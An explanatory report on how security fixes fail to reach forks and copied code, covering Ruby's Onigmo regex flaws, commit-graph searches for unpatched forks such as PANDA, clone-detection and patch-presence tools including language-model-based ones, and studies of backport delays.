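Ruby's maintenance policy partly explains the delay. The 3.3 series is in its security phase, when developers normally release only fixes for vulnerabilities, so a repair they consider an ordinary bug fix stays out. They made an exception and put all three repairs into 3.3.13 because GitLab had assigned CVEs to problems that depended on them. The advisory describes no such restriction on 3.4, so the policy doesn't explain why that series also lacked the repair. Perhaps the developers who fixed the double free thought it was a harmless crash and nobody asked for a backport, as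 happens in many projects.

Something similar may have happened with CVE-2026-110264, a flaw of maximum severity. GitHub numbers proposed changes in order, so a developer proposed the fix for this flaw, #16801, well before #19020. But #19020 reached users first, in Ruby 4.0.8, which still lacked #16801. The fix was apparently under public discussion before GitLab disclosed the flaw, although it's unclear from the number alone when developers accepted the change or whether they knew what it fixed.

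### Bug or vulnerability?

Ruby's developers did not request CVE numbers for the three bugs, "at least for now". They have generally considered it unsafe to compile a regular expression from untrusted input. On this view, the security hole is in the application that accepts an untrusted pattern, even though the faulty code is in Ruby. A practical argument for not requesting CVEs is that they would also trigger warnings about applications that use only their own developers' patterns, which the bugs do not affect.

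But Ruby's developers have not applied the principle consistently. In 2022, after what they describe as a comprehensive assessment, they assigned a CVE to another double free in regular expression compilation. In 2024 they assigned one to a flaw that exposed the contents of memory. Ruby's documentation is also unclear. It discusses untrusted patterns only as a way to tie up a program and recommends setting a timeout, so a developer could reasonably conclude that untrusted patterns are acceptable with a timeout. A timeout doesn't protect against the October bugs, and limiting the length of patterns isn't reliable either, because short patterns can trigger some of them.

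According to the advisory, the documentation doesn't make clear whether Ruby supports compiling untrusted patterns, and the developers will discuss it. The case for a CVE seems stronger than the case against, at least for these bugs, because GitLab, a major Ruby application, compiled untrusted patterns as part of its normal work, which made it possible to take over its servers.

Ruby's developers told users to track the bugs by GitLab's CVE numbers, for example in a security scanner. GitLab's records satisfy the CVE rules, but as The Hacker News points out, they name only GitLab as the affected product, so a scanner that finds an old version of Ruby on a machine can't match it to the bugs.

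A scanner could have been wrong about Alpine's server too. On October 22 it would have compared the server's version, 19.3.6, with the fixed version, 19.3.5, and reported no problem. Unlike the false alarms about PHP 5.3, this error would have left administrators unaware of a real flaw that they had just upgraded to remove.

On October 29 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-97229 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until November 1 to deal with it, according to Lee (2026) in *Weekly Security Brief*, whose table lists the product as GitLab. Security NEXT's *米当局、Ciscoセキュリティ製品と「GitLab」の脆弱性悪用に警鐘* (2026) reports that CISA also traced the flaw to Onigmo in Ruby and warned that it might affect other products. An organization that searched only for the product name would have missed that warning.

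Upgrading Ruby won't fix a copy of Onigmo in a program that doesn't use Ruby. For example, Fluent Bit, which collects and forwards log files, keeps Onigmo in its own source tree. Its maintainers would have to compare that code with Ruby's three changes to find out which bugs it has. The danger is probably smaller than in GitLab, because Fluent Bit's patterns normally come from the administrator who sets it up, so an attacker could rarely supply one. Still, nobody would know to check from reading the four CVE records.

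### Seven more flaws, and no fix for Ruby 3.2

On November 18, Ruby's *Security advisories* (2026) announced seven more flaws, in the regular-expression engine and in the code that converts text between upper and lower case. All three versions released on October 23 had these flaws, so people who had upgraded that day had to upgrade again 26 days later, to Ruby 4.0.10, 3.4.13 or 3.3.14.

This time the developers requested CVE numbers for all seven flaws. Four of them, like the October bugs, require an attacker to supply a pattern, and one of those four is again a double free during compilation. The advisory doesn't explain the change of approach, but it mentions working demonstrations that some of the flaws let an attacker run code remotely, which may have made them harder to treat as ordinary bugs. *Ruby Patches Ruby2Shell Vulnerability That Could Lead to RCE* (Arghire, 2026) reports that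 by November 20 one of the flaws, a memory overflow nicknamed Ruby2Shell, had the number CVE-2026-132825. Scanners could then begin to match at least that flaw to Ruby itself.

Ruby's developers credit four of the seven discoveries jointly to Anthropic and Stephan Lipp of the security firm Ada Logics. The advisory doesn't say whether Lipp and Anthropic used AI, though Anthropic was running its large AI search of open-source code at the time.

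Ruby 3.2 got no fixes in October or November. It reached end of life on April 1, 2026, with 3.2.11 as its last release, and the developers recommend moving to 3.4 or 4.0. In October, people who couldn't upgrade could protect themselves by not compiling patterns from untrusted input. That workaround became much less useful in November, because three of the new flaws need only crafted text, and even an application that changes the case of a user's text can be at risk. Anyone still on 3.2 has to move to a newer series or depend on a distribution or supplier to backport the fixes.

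## QEMU and PANDA: finding unpatched forks through shared history

GitLab told Ruby's developers about the bugs it had found, but most fork developers get no such notice. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched nearly all public code for forks that still lacked a fix by following Git history from the original projects into their forks. Their main example is PANDA, which forked from the emulator QEMU more than ten years ago and has rarely taken changes from it since.

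The flaw in the example, CVE-2019-13164, is in a small QEMU program that connects virtual machines to the host's network. An administrator lists the bridges that users may join. Linux allows only 15 characters in a bridge's name, but the program accepted longer ones, so a user could enter a name that passed the check but matched a forbidden bridge once it was cut to 15 characters. Pandit (2019) fixed this in *qemu-bridge-helper* by adding 11 lines that reject names that are too long. PANDA's history doesn't contain the fix.

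The OSV database can't report this because its list of affected commits comes only from QEMU's repository, so it leaves out commits that PANDA's developers added. With the range that Lefeuvre and colleagues used, OSV would warn someone who looked up a commit from before the split, which both projects share, but not someone who looked up the current version of PANDA.

### Walking through the global commit graph

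Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive, collects public source code from GitHub, GitLab and many other sites. It holds about 5 billion commits and stores each one only once, however many repositories contain it. The commits that QEMU and PANDA share therefore connect the two projects in a single graph, which a program can follow from one project to the other.

Lefeuvre and colleagues treat two repositories as forks of each other if they share at least one commit. This includes copies that somebody uploaded to a different site without using GitHub's "fork" button. In *Deforking the World of Code*, Mockus (2026) also groups repositories by shared commits and finds families of forks that GitHub's records can't show.

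Every commit except a project's first has at least one parent, the commit it builds on. A merge, which joins two lines of development, normally has two. For each flaw, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at the commit that introduced the flaw and mark it unpatched.
2. Move forward in time to every commit that builds on it, in any repository.
3. Mark a commit patched if it is the fix or if any of its parents is patched. Otherwise, mark it unpatched.
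4. When there are no commits left, record the flaw against all the unpatched ones.

In the hypothetical graph below, time runs from left to right. Commit A introduces a flaw and commit F fixes it. Three forks split from the upstream project after commit B.

```
Upstream   A---B---F---C
               |        \
Fork 1         +---D-----M---E
               |
Fork 2         +---G---F'---H
               |
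Fork 3         +---J---K
```

A and B are unpatched. F is the fix, and C is patched because its parent is F. In fork 1, D is unpatched, but the fork's developers then merge C from upstream. The merge commit M has one unpatched parent, D, and one patched parent, C, so the algorithm marks M and E patched. Fork 3 never takes the fix, so J and K stay unpatched.

Fork 2's developers cherry-pick the fix instead of merging it, which means they copy the change from F into a new commit, F′. The code is now safe, but F′ has a different hash from F and its only parent, G, is unpatched. The algorithm therefore marks F′ and H unpatched, which is a false alarm.

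Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.osv.commit_ranges* (2025) performs the same calculation as a subtraction. If desc(X) means X and every commit that descends from it, then in the simple case

vulnerable commits = desc(introduction) − desc(fix).

Here desc(A) contains all 12 commits, and desc(F) contains F, C, M and E. Removing those four leaves eight commits. A database built only from the upstream repository would list two of the eight, A and B.

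The rule for merges can also hide a real flaw. When the two sides of a merge have conflicting changes to the same lines, a developer has to choose between them. If fork 1's developers kept their own version of the faulty function at M, the fix is lost, but the algorithm still marks M and everything after it as patched.

None of this requires reading the source code, so it is fast enough to run on billions of commits. Lefeuvre and colleagues estimate that methods that examine each version's code would have taken between 2.4 and 30,000 years to do the same job.

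### Recognizing a copied fix by its patch ID

To avoid false alarms like the one in fork 2, the program needs to know that F′ is a copy of F. Git's cherry-pick command has an option, `-x`, that adds a line with the original commit's hash to the new commit's message. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched the archive for these lines and counted each copy they found as another fix. But the option is off by default, and many developers don't use it.

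A patch ID is a hash of a patch's added and removed lines and a few unchanged lines around them, so it doesn't depend on the commit message. The hash leaves out line numbers and, by default, whitespace. According to Git's manual, two patches with the same ID are "almost guaranteed to be the same thing".

QEMU's fix is a good example because QEMU itself has two copies of it. Pandit's original commit, 6f5d867, inserts two checks near lines 119 and 269. A cherry-pick of it, 03d7712, inserts the same checks near lines 109 and 259. The ten-line difference matches a July 2, 2019 edit in QEMU's file history that made the file ten lines longer. The cherry-pick's branch apparently lacked that edit. The commits have different hashes and line numbers, but the changed lines and their surroundings are identical, so the patch ID should be the same.

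Lefeuvre and colleagues name commit 03d7712 as the fix, while Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-13164* (2019) lists 6f5d867. A program that checked only for 03d7712 could mark QEMU's own main branch as vulnerable, because QEMU's log for the file contains 6f5d867 instead. In this case, the commit message for 03d7712 identifies 6f5d867 as the original, so a program can connect the two even without a patch ID.

A patch ID changes if a developer has to alter the fix, or if the fork's developers have edited the neighboring lines. The method is therefore weakest for forks that have changed the most, where a straight copy of the fix often won't apply. Someone still has to read the code to recognize an adapted fix.

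### From 2.2 million forks to 135 missing patches

The study combined a copy of the archive from May 16, 2024 with OSV records from November 27, 2024, so its counts predate the surge in AI-found bugs. It began with 7,162 repositories that OSV listed as having had a vulnerability, and found 2.2 million forks with at least one apparently vulnerable commit that didn't exist upstream. The forks were on 312 sites, though 97% were on GitHub. They were spread very unevenly across upstream repositories, with a mean of 432 forks per repository and a median of five.

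In 1.7 million of the forks, the latest commit on at least one branch still lacked a fix. Most of these were probably personal copies that nobody else used, so the researchers narrowed the list to forks with real users and serious flaws. One fork can lack several fixes, so from this stage on they counted pairs of one fork and one flaw.

| What remained after each stage | Forks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
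| Latest commit lacks a fix | 1.7 million | 53.5 million |
| More than 100 stars and more than 10 forks on GitHub | 1,364 | 30,665 |
| Severity of at least 7.0, main branch, active since the start of 2023 | not stated | 1,040 |
| All files that the fix changed still exist in the fork | 86 | 586 |
| Usable vulnerability record, and no copied fix found by patch ID | 41 | 195 |
| No equivalent fix found by reading the code | not stated | 135 |

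In the last stage, one researcher read each flaw's description and its fix, then checked whether each changed piece of code was missing from the fork. Of the 195 pairs, 135 lacked the fix and 60 had an equivalent one that the software had failed to detect. The precision, or share of warnings that were correct, was therefore 135 / 195 = 0.69.

Without patch IDs, the precision was only 0.41. At that precision, 135 correct warnings imply a total of about 330, so patch IDs removed roughly 135 false alarms. The researchers compared patch IDs separately for each fork in the sample, because the IDs were not yet available for the whole archive. They regard 0.69 as the fair measure of the method and 0.41 as the measure of their prototype. The lower figure is more relevant to the 1.7 million, which the prototype produced without patch IDs. In 2026, the instructions for Software Heritage's *swh-vulns*,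 a follow-up tool, still use a March dataset with "without_cherrypicks" in its name.

The researchers then wrote to the forks' maintainers about 127 of the 135 pairs, leaving out eight in forks that were deprecated or not meant for use. They received 13 replies, of which nine confirmed the flaw and four said the fork was not vulnerable.

### Are the forks really vulnerable?

The confirmation rate, 9/13, is also 0.69 by coincidence, but it supports the first figure less than the match suggests because the maintainers judged only pairs that had already passed the manual check. If they would have confirmed 9/13 of all 135 pairs, only about 93 of the original 195 warnings were right, or 48%. For the prototype without patch IDs, the share would be about 28%. These estimates are rough because, with 13 replies, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 87%, and maintainers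 who answer may not be typical.

The sample is also lopsided, with one fork accounting for 100 of the 195 pairs and another for eight. Without those two, precision falls to 0.60. Lefeuvre and colleagues call the outliers' effect limited, but four in ten warnings were wrong for the other 39 forks, compared with three in ten across the whole sample. Those 39 forks provide only about 52 missing patches as evidence of how the method works on an ordinary fork.

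Part of the disagreement with the maintainers comes from the word "vulnerable", which in the study means only that a known patch is absent. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-13164*, for example, an attacker can exploit that flaw only if the administrator's list allows every bridge or contains a name of at least 15 characters. Red Hat scores its severity at 2.5 out of 10, which would not have passed the study's severity filter, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.8. PANDA is a research tool for recording and replaying everything that a virtual machine does, and many of its users may never set up a network bridge.

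Poor vulnerability data causes both false alarms and missed flaws. The researchers had to discard 143 of the 347 flaws that reached the manual stage, often because the "fixed" commit was a whole release with many unrelated changes, which made it impossible to tell from the commit which lines repaired the flaw.

The starting point of a range can be wrong too. The record behind the PANDA example dates the flaw to QEMU's first Git commit, but QEMU's history shows that developers added the faulty program only in February 2012. A fork that split off before then would get a false warning, although the study's check for missing files should remove it. OSV's *CVE-2019-13164* (2019), which OSV last changed in July 2026, starts its range too late. It lists only QEMU 3.1 and 4.0.0 as affected, but Ubuntu also had to patch versions 2.0, 2.5 and 2.11. QEMU 3.1 came out in December 2018, long after PANDA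 had split off, so the same algorithm would probably miss PANDA using this newer record.

Nobody knows how many vulnerable forks the method misses, because no set of forks exists whose flaws are all known. The method doesn't cover private repositories, flaws for which OSV has no commit range, or code copied without its Git history. Finding such copies requires comparing the code itself. In the audit, the researchers also skipped flaws with no recorded fix and dropped a pair if the fork lacked even one file that the fix changed. In *Mapping known vulnerabilities to SWH*, Lorentz (2025) counted about 38,000 software packages in OSV's records that the archive contained and 55,000 from sources that it didn't support, mostly Red Hat and Ubuntu Pro. His talk also covered ways to find more cherry-picked fixes and to recalculate where flaws began.

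Multiplying 1.7 million by 0.41 to get 700,000 vulnerable forks would be unreliable, because the sample contained only popular, active forks left after several rounds of cleaning that the full list never had. The result could be too high or too low. An abandoned personal copy probably lacks the patch, because nobody has touched it, but few people run it. Mockus also warns that counts of raw repositories can exaggerate how widely code has spread by orders of magnitude, since the same commits appear in so many of them. The 135 missing patches that the researchers found by reading the code of popular forks are much better evidence that the problem is real.

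### Sony's kernel and forks without enough people

Sony maintains a community version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones. The researchers told its maintainers that it lacked the fixes for CVE-2021-45485 and CVE-2021-4154, and the maintainers applied them within days. The fixes were still missing in data from 2024, although both flaws have CVE numbers from 2021. The maintainers evidently had the time and skill to apply the fixes, so they most likely hadn't known they were missing. An automatic warning may be enough for a fork like this.

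The warnings would have to be selective, though. One of Sony's maintainers pointed out that the phones use ARM processors, so flaws in the kernel's code for x86 processors don't affect them, even though that code is still in the repository. A filter that ignored such files would remove some false alarms. Lefeuvre and colleagues also suggest that maintainers merge or cherry-pick fixes where they can, and put the CVE number in the commit message when they write a different fix, so that software can recognize the repair.

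Most of the maintainers who replied, however, accepted that their forks were vulnerable but said they didn't have the people to fix them. PANDA's maintainers had given a similar answer earlier, when someone used a different tool to find four other unfixed QEMU flaws in PANDA's code. They said that they had no dedicated development team and already knew of "lots of unfixed qemu bugs" in the fork, but would merge fixes if anyone sent them.

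More warnings won't help a project in this position much, whether they come from a commit graph or an AI model. Judging by the precision figures with and without the two outliers, the fork with 100 warnings lacked roughly 80 of those fixes. If each took half a day to apply, its maintainers would need about 40 working days, and upstream would publish more fixes in the meantime. Lefeuvre and colleagues think many of the flaws they found would be easy to fix, and call for tools that apply missing fixes as well as report them. PANDA's offer suggests that some maintainers would accept such help, but they would still need time to review each change and check that it didn't break anything their users rely on.

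## Finding vulnerable code that was copied without its history

A commit graph can't trace a single pasted function or library files copied into another project, such as the Onigmo code in Fluent Bit or the invented game engine's copy of Tern. Researchers find these copies by comparing the code itself, which is called clone detection.

### Four types of clone

Researchers sort clones into four types by how much they differ from the original. The example below shows Tern's faulty function, which copies one row of an image into a 4,096-byte buffer without checking the width.

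```c
/* Tern 2.1.0, and any exact clone of it */
void read_row(Image *img, uint8_t *in) {
    uint8_t row[4096];
    unsigned width = img->width;
    memcpy(row, in, width);
    draw(row, width);
}

/* Renamed clone */
void load_line(Picture *pic, uint8_t *src) {
    uint8_t buf[4096];
    unsigned w = pic->width;
    memcpy(buf, src, w);
    draw(buf, w);
}

/* Edited clone: one more statement */
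void load_line(Picture *pic, uint8_t *src) {
    uint8_t buf[4096];
    unsigned w = pic->width;
    rows_read++;
    memcpy(buf, src, w);
    draw(buf, w);
}

/* Functionally equivalent clone */
void load_line(Picture *pic, uint8_t *src) {
    uint8_t buf[4096];
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < pic->width; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
    draw(buf, pic->width);
}

/* Tern 2.4.3, repaired */
void read_row(Image *img, uint8_t *in) {
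    uint8_t row[4096];
    unsigned width = img->width;
    if (width > 4096) return;
    memcpy(row, in, width);
    draw(row, width);
}
```

Four types of clone have the original code's flaw. An exact clone (Type 1) can differ from the original in spacing and comments. A renamed clone (Type 2) also has different names, types or constants. An edited clone (Type 3) also has extra, missing or rearranged statements. A functionally equivalent clone (Type 4) does the same job with different code.

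Tern's repaired function differs from the vulnerable one by a single line, so it counts as an edited clone too. A program that measures only similarity can't distinguish that line, which removes the flaw, from the harmless extra line in the third function.

In *MVP*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues compared 34,019 vulnerable functions from ten projects with their repaired versions and found that 91.3% of the pairs were more than 70% similar. But 35.1% of the vulnerable copies they found were less than 70% similar to the known vulnerable function. A tool that reported every function more than 70% similar to a known vulnerable one would therefore flag most repaired functions and miss about a third of those vulnerable copies.

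### Hashing whole functions

VUDDY, published in 2017, avoids much of this problem by looking only for exact and renamed clones. It replaces the names and types in each function with standard placeholders, removes comments and spacing, and hashes the result. In the Tern example, `memcpy(row, in, width)` and `memcpy(buf, src, w)` would both become something like `CALL(VAR,PARAM,VAR)`, so the original and the renamed clone get the same hash. The repaired function gets a different hash because of its extra line. The edited clone also gets a different hash, so VUDDY misses it.

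Kim, Woo and colleagues, in *VUDDY*, accepted this limitation because developers often fix a flaw by adding one `if` statement. Linux kernel developers fixed CVE-2015-7550 just by reordering some statements. A tool that ignores small edits would also ignore these repairs.

Comparing hashes is fast. VUDDY took four days and seven hours to process 25,253 C and C++ projects with 8.7 billion lines of code, then searched each project in about a second. It reported 133,812 vulnerable functions, using a database that covered 1,764 CVEs. On the code of an Android phone, none of its reports were false, compared with 17.6% of those from ReDeBug, an older tool that matches groups of a few consecutive lines.

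VUDDY did much worse in a later test on ten projects. Xiao and colleagues reported that their own tool, MVP, improved on VUDDY's precision by 75.6% and on its recall, the share of real cases that a tool finds, by 65.8%. MVP's precision can't exceed 100%, so VUDDY's was at most 57% if the gain is relative, or below 25% if it is in percentage points.

### Looking for the flaw and the missing fix

MVP (2020) can recognize many edited clones because it ignores lines that have nothing to do with the flaw. It works in four steps:

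1. Replace the names of parameters and variables with standard symbols, and hash each statement separately.
2. Record which statements depend on each other. In Tern's function, the `memcpy` line depends on the line that sets `width`.
3. Start from the lines that the fix changed and follow these dependencies to collect the relevant statements. This gives one signature for the flaw and another for the fix.
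4. Report a function if it matches the flaw's signature but not the fix's.

MVP matches the edited clone of Tern's function because `rows_read++` doesn't affect the flaw. The repaired function contains the fix's signature, so MVP doesn't flag it. MVP would probably miss the functionally equivalent clone because it has no `memcpy` line.

Replacing names and text with symbols can also hide a fix. Developers fixed CVE-2018-7186 by changing `%s` to `%490s` in a string, which limits how many characters the program accepts. MVP therefore keeps these formatting codes when it replaces the rest of the text. Xiao and colleagues used MVP to find 97 new vulnerabilities in the ten projects, and 23 of those vulnerabilities received CVE numbers.

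*MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applied the same principle to open-source components that developers had modified. It reports a vulnerability only when the essential lines of the flaw are present and those of the fix are absent, and it searches only the code that a project has borrowed.

Two related tools, CENTRIS and V1SCAN, focus more on identifying the borrowed component. CENTRIS can recognize a library even if developers copied only some of its functions and changed them. It also discounts functions that the library borrowed from elsewhere, since these would point to the wrong source. V1SCAN combines the component's version with a comparison of the code. For example, if the game engine's developers had deleted `read_row` from their copy of Tern 2.1.4, V1SCAN could drop a warning that was based only on the version number. OSV's scanner relies on the estimated version alone.

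### Bitcoin, Ethereum and 16 of their forks

Comparing code is also useful for forks that do keep their Git history, because their developers may have repaired a flaw by hand. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) tested this by checking 11 Bitcoin forks for 32 security fixes from Bitcoin, and five Ethereum forks for six fixes from Ethereum. Only four of the Bitcoin fixes had CVE numbers, so a scanner that relies on CVEs would not have looked for the other 28.

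The tool BlockScope searches a fork for lines similar to those around a fix. It then compares the code at that spot with the original, allowing for lines that developers have added, deleted or moved. Because it doesn't have to compare every function, it checked all 11 Bitcoin forks in less than two minutes.

Thirteen of the 16 forks lacked at least one fix. BlockScope found 101 unfixed flaws and the researchers found nine more by hand, 110 in all. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite the study's total as 116. Dogecoin had 16 of the 32 Bitcoin flaws and Ravencoin had 15.

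| Type of clone | Unfixed flaws | Found by BlockScope | Found by ReDeBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| Renamed | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Edited | 56 | 48 | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 101 | 57 |

About half of the flaws were in edited clones, which a tool like VUDDY would miss. The study didn't cover functionally equivalent clones.

The researchers also showed that an attack on the original project can work on its forks with few changes. They adapted a published attack on CVE-2021-3401, a flaw in Bitcoin's desktop program, to all five affected forks. For CVE-2019-15947, which can expose the contents of a user's wallet after a crash, they adapted an existing script to six forks.

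By July 26, 2022, the forks' developers had fixed 30 of the 110 flaws and accepted ten more reports. They had acknowledged another 34 without saying they would fix them, and rejected four. They had not replied to the other 32. Yi and colleagues found that developers were more likely to fix a flaw if it had a CVE number. For example, Dogecoin's developers quickly released a new version after fixing two flaws with CVE numbers, but put others without CVE numbers on a to-do list.

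### Copies fixed another way, and copies too old to match

BlockScope raised nine false alarms and missed nine flaws, giving it 91.8% precision and 91.8% recall. The causes of these errors are likely to affect other tools that compare code.

Seven of the false alarms involved forks that were safe because they had never taken the faulty code. Bitcoin's developers had added a queue that an attacker could fill until the computer ran out of memory (CVE-2018-17145). They fixed this by deleting the function that let outsiders add to the queue. Dogecoin still had that function but had never adopted the queue. BlockScope reported the flaw in Dogecoin and three other forks because it found the function there.

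In the other two false alarms, the forks had taken Bitcoin's first fix, which Bitcoin's developers later replaced with a better one. BlockScope looked for the newer fix and didn't recognize the older one.

BlockScope missed nine flaws, all in code that was too old. Bitcoin's developers had changed the code around each flaw before fixing it, so the lines BlockScope searched for didn't exist in the forks. This is a serious weakness, because the forks furthest behind upstream are probably the most likely to lack fixes.

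False alarms were far more common in a larger test that Tan, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024). They ran four detectors, including VUDDY and MVP, on nine major versions of the Linux kernel and the database Redis. Overall, 76.2% of the warnings were false.

Tan and colleagues then checked the history of each reported function for a change that resembled the fix. This can reveal that a flaw has been fixed even though the function's current code is identical to the vulnerable version. That can happen when developers apply a fix, replace it with a better one somewhere else and then undo the first.

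This check removed 65.1% of the false alarms without discarding any real vulnerabilities. The researchers report that the false alarm rate fell from 76.2% to 26.6%, but the second figure appears to be a share of the original warnings, because removing 65.1% of 76.2 leaves 26.6. For every 100 original warnings, about 24 real and 27 false ones remained, so more than half of the remaining warnings were false. The check also needs a record of what happened to the code after someone copied it. Public repositories usually have this record for vendored code, but downloaded source archives don't.

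### Checking compiled programs for a fix

Many copies are inside devices and commercial products whose makers release only compiled programs. Researchers check these with patch presence tests. Each test looks for one specific patch, not for vulnerabilities in general (*PS3*, 2023). It normally needs the source code of the fix and two compiled reference programs, one vulnerable and one repaired.

The vulnerable and patched versions of a function can be almost identical. For example, the fix for CVE-2018-14461, a flaw in the network traffic viewer tcpdump, changes the number 8 to 12 in two checks. But compiling the same code with a different compiler or different settings can change most of a function's instructions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a test for the patch has to tolerate the differences caused by compilation and still be precise enough to recognize the fix.

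An optimizing compiler may also inline a function, merging it into the code that calls it. The tcpdump function is inlined, so a tool that searches for a matching function can't find it. Many earlier tests needed a person or another program to identify the right function first. PS3 uses symbolic values in place of real data to work out what the function does, and React, another recent test, uses a mathematical solver to compare the functions' behavior.

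*Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchAlign, which finds copies of vulnerable code and checks whether they have been fixed. It searches small windows of code inside every function and improves the ranking of candidates using the functions that call them or that they call. A language model then filters out unrelated candidates, compares the rest with the vulnerable and repaired versions, and classifies each by which version it behaves like.

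The researchers tested PatchAlign on 62 CVEs in FFmpeg, OpenSSL, tcpdump and libxml2. For each CVE, they compiled the vulnerable and repaired versions in four ways, making 496 programs, half of them vulnerable.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Programs where it found no relevant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS3, with help for inlined functions | 69% | 72% | 130 |
| React | 76% | 71% | 125 |
| React, with PatchAlign's search | 70% | 92% | 9 |
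| PatchAlign, reading decompiled code | 98% | 96% | 20 |

The third row shows that finding the code is only part of the problem. With PatchAlign's search, React found more of the vulnerable programs but also wrongly flagged 100 of the 248 repaired ones, compared with five for PatchAlign. PatchAlign worked best on decompiled code, which is C-like code that a program reconstructs from machine instructions. It was correct in all 468 cases where it found the code and reached a definite verdict.

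This is strong evidence that a language model can recognize a known fix despite a compiler's changes. But the programs all came from the original projects' code, so the test doesn't measure how well PatchAlign works when a device maker has rewritten the function or repaired it differently.

The test can also be hard to set up, because old software may no longer compile. *Lares* (2025) avoids this by having a language model compare the compiled program directly with the source code of the function and its fix.

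### Language models as judges of copied source code

*VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for vulnerable copies in source code. It starts with 9,539 known vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. It converts each function to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code, and picks out functions in other projects that resemble a vulnerable one. It discards any closer to the repaired version. It then prompts Claude Sonnet 4 with the vulnerable function, the repaired function and the suspected copy to classify whether the copy still has the flaw.

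Bui and colleagues ran VulCoCo and several other tools on ten popular projects with about 248,000 functions, and checked the results by hand. VulCoCo found 127 vulnerable copies and raised 98 false alarms, a precision of 56%. FIRE, which checks how data flows through a function, raised no false alarms but found only 17 copies. ReDeBug found 18 and raised 24 false alarms, while MOVERY found 11 and raised 12. The researchers had to rebuild part of MOVERY, so its result may not be fully representative.

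VulCoCo's reported recall is 100%, but this only means that no other tool found a copy it had missed. The similarity threshold was also set stricter than in the laboratory tests to save money on the language model, so VulCoCo may have missed copies that no tool found.

A tool's results can vary widely between tests. SrcVul compares the parts of a program related to a flaw, and Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali (2025) described it as scalable and precise. But on Bui's ten projects it returned millions of matches, and none of the 100 that the researchers sampled was a vulnerable copy.

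Some of VulCoCo's errors came from the model flagging code for reasons unrelated to the original flaw. In the image editor Aseprite, it flagged a function that enlarges parts of an image, citing how the function reads from an array. The original flaw didn't involve arrays. Its fix had changed the type of one pointer, which looks like routine tidying if you see only that function. The model didn't identify the fix's purpose, so it picked out something else that looked dangerous. It also missed some flaws in long functions, averaging 64 lines, where the fix had changed only one to three lines.

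On a laboratory benchmark of 1,000 clones, the model's check raised the share of correct first-ranked matches from 85.6% to 94.9%. But Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 800 of those clones, and real ones may be harder to judge. Models have improved a lot since this version, which was in use by June 2025, so the error rate in real projects may now be lower.

PatchAlign's 98% precision and VulCoCo's 56% are not directly comparable, partly because half of the programs in PatchAlign's test were vulnerable, while VulCoCo had a much harder search in which very few functions were vulnerable copies. If someone ran PatchAlign on 1,000 programs of which only 20 lacked the fix, it would find about 19 of those 20 at the rates in its test. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 980, or about 20 programs, so only about half of its warnings would be correct.

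### Can an attacker reach the flaw?

A project can contain a copied vulnerable function and still be safe if nothing in the program calls it or if outsiders can't control its input. Bui and colleagues used their detection tool, VulCoCo, to find vulnerable copies and sent 400 proposed fixes to 284 projects. By June 7, 2025, maintainers had merged 75 of the fixes, and the work had led to 15 published CVEs. Maintainers had closed another 89, mostly because the project never used the function, even though VulCoCo had correctly identified it as a vulnerable copy. The other 236 had received no response.

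VulCoCo gives the model one function at a time, so the model can't determine whether anything calls that function. Several maintainers asked for proof that their own software was vulnerable, but the researchers found this difficult to provide. Without such proof, a search for vulnerable copies can add to the triage work that already overwhelms many projects.

An AI agent can do more, because it can read the rest of the repository and run code. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes InfraScope, a system of agents that looks for variants of known flaws in software that trains and runs AI models. One agent works out how a known flaw is triggered and which parts of another project do a similar job. A second inspects those parts, and a third writes a proof of concept, a small demonstration attack, to test whether the flaw can be exploited there.

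In one case, InfraScope started from a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a program for training language models. A user could supply a path to a malicious file, and loading the file would run the code in it. InfraScope found the same flaw in ms-swift, a similar program, even though ms-swift passed the path in a separate command instead of an ordinary function call. A search for matching lines or the same chain of function calls could easily have missed it.

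The researchers gave InfraScope eight known flaws and 20 projects. It reported 31 problems, of which 24 (77%) were real. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found about 4% more real problems from the same starting information but used over seven times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. So a general agent can already do this kind of search, and the specialized system's main advantages were lower cost and fewer false alarms.

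The test was small and covered only one kind of software. A demonstration may be much harder to build for a camera or a router, because the agent needs the right hardware or a good simulation of it. Seven of the 31 reports were wrong even with the verification step.

A working demonstration against a realistic setup is good evidence that an attacker can reach the flaw. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the copy is safe, because a better model or a more patient attacker might succeed. Whether an attacker can reach the flaw can also depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as who can supply patterns to a particular company's installation of Fluent Bit.

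## How long fixes take to reach release branches, Android kernels and container images

The searches in the previous two sections can show that a copy lacks a fix today. To measure backport lag, researchers also need to know when the fix became public and when it reached the copy.

Three large studies have collected dates like these. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) covers older release branches of 26 popular open-source projects. *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports how long kernel fixes took to reach Android phones. *Death Is Not the End* (Tekin, Suciu and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fixes took to reach container images, using six and a half years of data.

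| Copies | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release branches | Original fix | Fix ported to an older branch | 608 branches, 806 CVEs | 40 days on average, for fixes that arrived | Over 80% of affected branch-and-CVE pairs had no fix |
| Android phones | First public commit of the fix | First phone firmware with the fix | Over 20 phone models, over 600 kernel images | About half take 200 days or more | 10% to 30% take a year or more |
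| Container images | Publication of the flaw, or its arrival in the image if later | First image without the flaw | 756,313 images, 9,156 CVEs | Median of 134.5 days for critical flaws, 247.4 for high-severity ones | 28.4% of flaws from base images still open when the study ended |

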